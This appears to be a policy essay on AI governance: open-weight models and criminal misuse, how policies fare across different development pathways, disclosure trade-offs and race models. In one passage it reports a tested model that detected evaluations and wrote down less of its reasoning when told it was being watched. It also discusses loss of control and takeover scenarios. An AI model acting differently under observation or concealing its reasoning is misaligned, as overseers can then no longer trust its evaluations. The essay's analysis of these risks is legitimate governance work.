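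Running a model becomes cheaper too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year earlier or less. As long as developers keep publishing models like these, few criminals have a reason to train their own. If developers stopped, criminals' ability to train models themselves would matter more, because it would limit how long a ban could keep any fixed level of capability out of their reach.

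### Whether defenders can use the interval

The lag gives defenders some time with better models than criminals have. In software, they can use it to find and repair flaws. This protects people only if

$$a + f + u < L,$$

where *a* is how long defenders wait for access to the new model, *f* is how long they take to find and fix the flaws, *u* is how long users take to install the updates, and *L* is the lag before criminals have a comparable model. Suppose defenders get access after one month, fix the flaws in another, and users take three months to update. The total is five months, which is soon enough if the lag is six months but too late if it is four.

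Restricted release helps by making *a* smaller and *L* larger. When Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners before the public, some defenders got a head start. But a small organisation outside the programme gains nothing until it installs a repair from a supplier.

Publishing a repair can also alert attackers to the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. This worked for six releases and cost about $1,000 each time. For flaws like these, the time between publishing a fix and delivering it matters most. It may be days or weeks, and shortening it would help more than a better model for finding flaws.

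Biological attacks are harder to defend against. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models already outperformed PhD-level experts on some questions about laboratory work, including how to fix failed experiments. A better model might help defenders design a vaccine quickly, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of people. A model's answers aren't enough to carry out an attack, though, because attackers also need practical skill and materials, as Aum Shinrikyo's failures showed.

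How well a defence works depends partly on what the attacker wants. Defences that stop most attacks can ruin a ransomware gang's business, because the gang needs many victims who can pay. The same defences may not be enough against a terrorist group that wants mass casualties, because it may need to succeed only once.

### The case for open weights

The permanence of an open release also appeals to users, because the developer cannot change the model or take it away. AISI points out that users can run an open model without sending their data to its developer, and can adapt it to their own work. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which some safety research requires, including some of AISI's own.

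Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue is probably right about organisations with good security staff, but Papadatos is probably right about most others.

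Open models can also check concentrated power. A company that offers the only good model can decide who uses it, and its government can overrule that decision, as the Commerce Department did when it cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. Neither can take back weights that people have already downloaded. Courts, journalists and opposition parties could use an open model to examine a government's actions even if every closed developer refused to serve them.

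Open models offer only limited protection against a seizure of power. An open model six months behind the leader may be a good enough check today, but not once the leader has automated its research. Whoever owns the most chips can also run far more copies of the same model. The public also depends on the developers of open models, who may stop releasing them in order to sell access or because their government tells them to. Still, people who fear a seizure of power more than terrorism have a serious reason to accept some extra misuse.

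Supporters of openness also argue that a release should be judged by how much it adds to what criminals could do without it. Now that Kimi K3's weights are public, for example, another open model of the same ability adds little danger. This is a fair argument for any single release, but it can justify a long series of them, each only slightly more dangerous than the last. It also gives no reason to publish the first model that passes a dangerous threshold.

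### What could slow the spread

Securing model weights to SL3 is worthwhile for any model that would be dangerous in criminal hands, and it doesn't require governments to agree on anything. Its value depends on what others publish. If an equally capable open model appears six months later, the security will have delayed criminals by six months. That may be enough time to repair important software, but securing weights won't keep general AI from criminals permanently.

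Cloud companies could check the identity of anyone renting large amounts of computing power and refuse suspicious customers. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers. At $2 an hour per chip, a $1 billion training run would occupy about 228,000 H100 chips for three months, so very few customers would need checking. A $10 million run would take about 2,300 chips and a $1 million run about 230, which many ordinary businesses might rent. Screening therefore becomes more intrusive and less useful as training gets cheaper. It does even less to stop people who only want to run a model on their own machines.

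**Limiting open release.** Developers could test a model for dangerous capabilities before publishing its weights, and delay or withhold them if it fails. Withholding a model is reversible, since the developer can publish it later if it proves safe, but a developer can never withdraw a dangerous model after releasing it.

Developers could also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues removed text about hazardous biology from a small model's training data and found that the model resisted considerable further training on that material. It could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt. Filtering would probably work less well for hacking, which relies heavily on the same skills as ordinary programming.

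Restricting open models requires every capable developer to cooperate. An American ban would not stop Moonshot AI or Z.ai from publishing, and American users could download their models. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for checking frontier models does not cover open ones. A narrow agreement between the United States and China not to publish models above a set danger threshold might suit both governments, since criminals threaten both countries. But they would have to agree on the tests, and developers elsewhere might eventually cross the threshold too.

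**Resilience.** Better defences help whether criminals downloaded the model, stole it or trained it themselves, and many would be worthwhile even without AI. Defences against hacking include automatic updates, backups that attackers cannot reach, and money for hospitals and local governments that cannot afford security staff. To guard against biological attacks, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders, and governments can monitor for new diseases and prepare to produce vaccines quickly.

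Resilience takes time to build, though, and thousands of separate organisations have to pay for it. It is also uneven, so an attacker can look for a hospital that has not updated its systems. Restrictions on model weights and releases are therefore most valuable when they focus on the few capabilities that will take longest to defend against, such as help with making a pandemic virus, and when governments and companies use the extra months to repair weak points.

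## How the best policy depends on the pathway

Guarding model weights can delay criminals, but it doesn't stop a company from hiding its best model. It may even help the company do so, because tighter security leaves fewer employees who know enough to raise the alarm.

Most AI policies depend on the pathway in this way, for three reasons:

1. A policy works only if certain things are true about who controls the AI, who can see it and who can copy it. A reporting rule, for example, needs a developer that obeys the law and an official who acts on the report.
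2. Those things differ between pathways.
3. So a policy that reduces the danger on one pathway can do nothing on another, or make matters worse.

The case for delaying the release of new models depends on the pathway. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, and the American lead might survive. That favors delay in a race between countries. But METR estimates that insiders already have the best models to themselves for about two months, and the delay would extend that to eight, which is a reason to oppose it if the main concern is secret development.

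### Whether technical safety matters more

Some people think technical safety matters far more than who builds AGI, because a system that escapes human control is dangerous whoever built it. They would put the effort into safety research and worry less about governance.

A reliable safety method that took no extra time and didn't reduce performance would help on every pathway. But real methods tend to do one or the other, and a developer has to be in a position to accept that. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead would have to let a rival pass. He also imagines a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In both cases, whether anyone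 uses the available method depends on the pathway.

Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, gives a recent example. By her account, safety testers found that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez adds that OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

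Technical safety also leaves out misuse. A perfectly obedient system could help its owner seize power, or help a terrorist who had stolen it.

The objection is more serious if safety is so difficult that no developer could achieve it in time. Barnett and Scher (2025), both at MIRI, come close to this view in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They think that making advanced AI safe could take decades. But they conclude that the world needs to be able to stop development, and the ability to do that again depends on who controls the projects and who can see them.

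### Whether anyone can predict the pathway

Governments can take the possible pathways into account without firmly predicting which one AI development will follow. The Centre for Future Generations designed its scenarios so that policymakers could test policies against several futures and look for ones that work in all of them. A rough probability is often enough too. If a policy is worthwhile as long as racing is less than 70 per cent likely, someone who puts the chance at 20 per cent and someone who puts it at 60 per cent can both support it.

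Trying to predict the pathway is also partly the wrong aim, because policies change it. Bostrom points out that if companies reveal what their models can do, a government can see when to step in, which makes nationalisation more likely. If they publish their code and methods instead, development spreads to more places and is harder for any government to take over.

The objection does show that laws may be too slow to keep up with changes in the pathway. New York's RAISE Act takes effect just over a year after the governor signed it. At the usual rate, the best public model would change about eight times in that period. A law that suits only today's situation could be out of date before it takes effect.

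### Six responses on five pathways

The table shows the likely effect of each response on each pathway. The covert project here is a rival state's. Bold type marks where a response that helps on some other pathways is likely to do harm.

| | Company secrecy | Open racing | Government project | Covert state project | Spread to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public disclosure** | Helps: outsiders can check safety claims | **May harm: rivals who learn that they are nearly level may cut precautions** | Helps: courts and legislators can see what officials have | Little effect: a state that hides a project will not report it | Helps a little: defenders learn what to prepare for |
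| **Securing weights** | Mixed: stops thieves, but fewer staff can expose wrongdoing | Helps: a leader can pause without a thief catching up | Helps: foreign spies get less | Helps: the project cannot start from a stolen model | Helps for some months, until an open model catches up |
| **Centralisation** | Mixed: officials can see the model, but there are fewer rivals to expose it | Helps at home, though foreign rivals may speed up | **Harms: removes the last developers that officials do not run** | Mixed: merging chips may extend the lead or make the rival hurry | Helps a little: fewer places to steal from, but open models remain |
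| **Verified limits** | Helps: checks on chips cover unreleased models too | Helps most: each side can slow down without losing its place | Helps if rival governments admit inspectors | **May harm: the honest side slows down and the cheat does not** | Little effect once training needs few chips |
| **Threatened sabotage** | Little effect: rivals cannot threaten a project they have not noticed | Mixed: may slow both sides or drive both into hiding | May help: rivals can see a large public project and threaten it | **May harm: poor information can lead to an attack on the wrong site** | No effect: a gang has no large data centre to attack |
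| **Resilience** | Helps, though defenders do not know what is coming | Helps: limits the damage from hasty releases | Little effect on a coup from inside | Helps against hacking, less against new weapons | Helps most: works however criminals got the model |

Some of these entries depend on timing. Centralisation looks best while several companies are racing and the government has little control over any of them. If officials already run a leading project, merging the remaining companies into it adds little safety and removes the people best able to examine what the government has built.

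Verified limits on AI development could backfire if one side cheats, but the harm depends on how large a project that side can hide and how soon inspectors find it.

The responses can also undermine each other. Barnett and Scher note that threatening sabotage works as a deterrent only if a project's security is strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival states to see the project and damage it. A government that helps its companies reach the highest security level therefore weakens mutual deterrence, though the added security may be worth it.

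Resilience is the only response that helps on at least one pathway and does no clear harm on any of them. It may still not be enough. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defence alone, partly because of biological weapons.

### When public disclosure pays

Disclosure is the most awkward case of a policy that helps on one pathway and harms on another, because companies may be racing and keeping secrets at the same time. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose for now that only one of these problems will matter, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent either way if companies disclose nothing. Disclosure would cut the chance to 12 per cent on the secret pathway, by bringing in outside scrutiny, but raise it to 23 per cent in a race.

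If *p* is the chance that the pathway is a race, disclosure lowers the overall risk when

$$12(1-p) + 23p < 20, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \tfrac{8}{11} \approx 73\%.$$

Disclosure therefore lowers the overall risk unless racing is more than about 73 per cent likely. If there is a 50 per cent chance of racing, disclosure lowers the risk from 20 to 17.5 per cent.

The starting risk of 20 per cent drops out, and only the changes matter. If disclosure removes *B* percentage points of risk on the secret pathway and adds *C* in a race, the threshold is

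$$p^{*} = \frac{B}{B+C}.$$

| Assumption | *B* | *C* | Disclosure pays if the chance of a race is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| Nobody with authority acts on what companies reveal | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Rivals are very hostile and often nearly level | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Secrecy starts out twice as dangerous, and disclosure removes the same share of the risk | 16 | 3 | 84% |
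| Rivals mostly learn that they are far apart, and relax | 8 | below 0 | Any level: it always pays |

The value for *C* in the third row comes from the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. In the worst case considered earlier, letting two hostile teams see each other's capabilities raised the chance of disaster by about 8 percentage points.

Disclosure makes no difference to the risk if the pathway is a covert state project, so whether it lowers the overall risk depends on how likely a race is compared with company secrecy. With the original numbers, disclosure lowers the risk unless a race is more than 8/3, or about 2.7, times as likely as company secrecy. If the chances were 40 per cent for a covert project, 40 per cent for a race and 20 per cent for secrecy, a race would be twice as likely as secrecy, and disclosure would still lower the risk slightly.

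The assumption that only one problem will matter is harder to defend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy. If a company hides its best model while rivals are close behind, disclosure has both effects. If the effects simply add up, disclosure lowers the risk by 8 points and raises it by 3, so it still helps. But they may not add up, since a company under pressure from rivals might ignore the outsiders' warnings.

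### Why disclosure does not always worsen a race

The value of *C* is the most disputed part of the calculation. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the race model to include luck. In the original, the team with the highest score (capability minus safety) always wins. In theirs, two states with scores *k*₁ and *k*₂ compete, and the first wins with probability

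$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}.$$

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the enmity between teams. The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, meaning how reliably the better score wins. A state ahead by 0.1 has a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6, and over 99 per cent if it is 50.

In this model, telling states about each other's capabilities has two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut their precautions to win. The second effect is larger when the race is very decisive, because a small cut in safety can then determine the winner. The first is larger when luck plays a large part, because such a cut then does little to improve a state's chance of winning. In one example with high enmity (0.9), the balance changes at *m* = 6, where *m* measures how decisive the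 race is. Below that, it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

It is hard to say how decisive the race to AGI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology improves on an existing one and researchers know how to make progress. Companies training ever larger models by familiar methods seem to fit that description. But the leading companies swap places every few weeks, which suggests that a small lead does little to determine who wins. If automated research let the first company get far ahead, the race would become more decisive and disclosure more dangerous.

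History offers examples of both effects. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would soon have hundreds, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about mass production. When the Americans learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four, the United States had 40, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Reliable information might have prevented some of this buildup. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race, perhaps because its rivals did not know how far behind they were. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, and each has other possible explanations.

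The missile case suggests that companies should have to publish results that outsiders can check. A vague claim about an astonishing unreleased model gives rivals a reason to hurry without showing them how far behind they are. Even accurate results could push a losing company towards unsafe development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choose unsafe development because of the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race, and found that the cause was falling behind. The experiment is much simpler than running a company, but its result is a reason not to set *C* at zero.

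### Publishing capabilities but not methods

Companies could reveal what their models can do without revealing how they built them. Bostrom argues that society can prepare for advanced AI if it knows projects' capabilities and plans, even without the technical details. He thinks sharing safety techniques is clearly good as long as it reveals little else. He worries more about publishing code and algorithms, because it narrows the gap between competitors and may leave the leader unable to pause.

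Withholding methods therefore prevents one kind of harm, rivals catching up by copying. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, supports this concern. In it, a state that is behind and only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

But withholding methods does not prevent the harm in the race model, where teams cut their precautions because they know each other's *capabilities*. How much it helps depends on how much of the added risk comes from copying rather than racing. Suppose that copying accounts for 2 of the 3 points of added risk, and that outsiders are less useful without technical details, which cuts the benefit on the secret pathway from 8 points to 6. The threshold then rises to 6/7, or 86 per cent. If none of the added risk comes from copying, the threshold falls to 6/9, or 67 per cent, and withholding methods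 makes disclosure slightly less worthwhile.

Companies could also report to a regulator in confidence. This tells rivals nothing, but brings in far fewer people to look for mistakes. If it removes 3 points of risk on the secret pathway and adds none in a race, the options compare as follows:

| | Risk on the secret pathway | Risk in a race | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 20% | 20% | 8 points |
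| Full public disclosure | 12% | 23% | 3 points |
| Capabilities but not methods | 14% | 21% | 2 points |
| Confidential report to a regulator | 17% | 20% | 5 points |

Full disclosure is best if the chance of a race is below 50 per cent, publishing capabilities alone is best between 50 and 75 per cent, and a confidential report is best above that. Disclosing nothing is never best with these numbers. A government that is unsure of the odds could reasonably start with publishing capabilities alone.

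### Choosing without a forecast

The table's last column can be used to choose a policy without estimating how likely each pathway is. Regret is how much more risk an option carries than the best option for the pathway that occurs. Publishing capabilities but not methods has the smallest worst-case regret, as it is never more than 2 points worse than the best option. Choosing by smallest worst-case regret is useful when people cannot agree on probabilities, but it is a mistake when they can. If everyone were 95 per cent sure of a race, for example, the confidential report would be better.

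Fist and colleagues use "low-regret" more loosely. They are unsure how dangerous automated AI research will be and whether slowing it down would do more good than harm, so they looked for measures that make sense anyway. A measure had to pass five tests:

- It targets only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little, or has clear benefits, even if automated research proves unlikely.
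- It does not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries.
- It does not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

Their 23 recommendations cover transparency, the government's own expertise, risk management, verification, resilience, diplomacy and competition with China. They favour acting now partly because they fear a public backlash could otherwise produce badly designed laws, such as broad bans on new data centres.

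These tests mostly cover whether automated research is dangerous, not who will build AGI, so a measure can pass them and still depend on the pathway. Government expertise, research on verification and resilience are useful on most pathways. Competing with China is more doubtful. Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead to gain time for managing risks, which works if the leader uses the time for that and China does not respond by racing harder. In a government project, a longer lead could also increase the power of whoever runs the project.

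Weight security, whistleblower protection and incident reporting also help on several pathways, and they may be politically possible in the United States. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks large majorities in both parties would support requiring companies to stop China from stealing their model weights. He sees some signs of similar support for the other two measures. Democrats won both chambers, but cross-party support still matters because overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

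### Barnett and Scher's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher start from a much darker view. They think the present course is likely to end in catastrophe, possibly including human extinction, and describe four ways governments might respond:

- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Later they use it, perhaps for decades.
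- **US National Project.** The American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch.** Companies carry on with little government interference, much as they do now.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** Countries keep AI weak by threatening to damage each other's projects.

They rate each scenario on four dangers. "Lock-in" means that a harmful state of affairs, such as a global dictatorship, becomes permanent.

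| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings favour a halt, but they seem to apply to a halt that works. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback but don't adjust the ratings for it. A failed attempt, in which some countries stop and others continue in secret, might be more like a race. The ratings are also Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and someone who thinks AI will be fairly easy to control would give the National Project and Light-Touch lower ratings for loss-of-control risk.

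The scenarios are most useful for thinking about how one situation turns into another. Barnett and Scher do not expect Light-Touch to last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armed forces. It could become a National Project, or countries could build an Off Switch directly. Either Light-Touch or a National Project could frighten rivals into threatening sabotage. If the countries involved then agreed to monitor each other more closely, the result could be something like an Off Switch. An agreement could also collapse back into threats if inspectors caught one side cheating. A policy that suits the present situation therefore also has to suit the ones that could follow.

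Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions and mark the most important ones by scenario. Those they consider relevant to all four scenarios include how much computing power frontier AI will need, how to protect algorithmic secrets, and what companies and governments should do in an AI emergency. These three are good places to start for anyone who cannot tell which scenario is coming.

### Keeping options open

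Barnett and Scher disagree with Fist and colleagues about the danger, but they recommend some of the same preparation. Both groups want better security and verification, and want the government to see more of what happens inside companies. Barnett and Scher want to be able to stop frontier AI worldwide. Fist and colleagues would instead set thresholds for dangerous automated research and give companies that crossed them incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also want existing AI to spread faster if possible, whereas Barnett and Scher accept slower benefits in exchange for safety.

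People can agree on the preparation because it does not commit them to either plan. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, makes this point about the employees' statement of July 2026, which asked only for the tools to slow development. Someone who doubts the tools will ever be needed can still want them to exist. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, likewise writes that the recommendations from Fist and colleagues would give countries, especially the United States, more options.

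Preparing policy options early is most valuable when they take a long time to create. If monitoring equipment for chips takes three years to develop and governments get one year's warning, they have to start before they know whether they will need it. If they never need it, some of the research will have been wasted.

It also helps to prefer decisions that governments can undo. They can repeal a reporting rule within months, but splitting up a merged national project would be much harder, and nobody can recall published model weights. Uncertainty about the pathway is therefore a better argument for trying reporting rules than for centralisation.

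An Off Switch would itself be dangerous if one government controlled it, because that government could shut down everyone else's AI and keep its own. Barnett and Scher accept that someone could abuse the switch for authoritarian ends, and they suggest careful design and shared enforcement between countries. If a government already runs the leading project, sharing enforcement matters more than how quickly the switch works.

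### Signs that should change the plan

Governments could decide in advance which events would make them change policy. They would then have less to argue about in a crisis and be less tempted to explain away bad news.

| Sign | What it suggests | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A company stops releasing its best models but keeps adding chips and cutting research staff | Secret automated research | Send in outside evaluators and require it to disclose capabilities |
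| One company stays ahead for many months instead of a few weeks | The race is becoming less close, and power more concentrated | Worry less about disclosure and more about checks on the leader |
| Officials gain the power to start and stop training and to take the finished model | A government project, whatever its official name | Put safeguards against a seizure of power in place before training finishes |
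| Monitored chips disappear, or a rival's researchers suddenly stop publishing | A possible covert project | Request inspections and check for innocent explanations before threatening anyone |
| Open models gain a dangerous ability faster than defenders can prepare for it | Spread to outsiders | Delay the release of weights with that ability and pay for defences |

Each sign has innocent explanations. A company may stop releasing models because customers dislike them, and a chip may stop reporting because it is broken. A government should therefore respond to a single weak sign with a modest, reversible step such as an inspection, and save drastic measures for when several strong signs support the same conclusion.

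Speed matters as much as accuracy. Barnett and Scher point out that threatening sabotage works only if countries can detect and respond to a dangerous project within its "breakout time", the time it needs to secretly exceed the permitted level. Suppose detection takes three months and a response takes one. That is fast enough if breakout takes six months, but not if automated research cuts it to two. Countries would then need to monitor more closely or lengthen the breakout time by dismantling some data centres, as naval powers scrapped warships under a 1922 treaty.

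Governments would probably miss some of these signs now. A 2026 workshop report from CSET, Georgetown University's technology policy centre, found that nearly all the evidence on how far companies have automated AI research comes from what they choose to publish, which is patchy. It adds that recent transparency laws do not focus on this. A company could therefore replace most of its researchers with AI, the clearest sign of the secret pathway, without having to tell the public.
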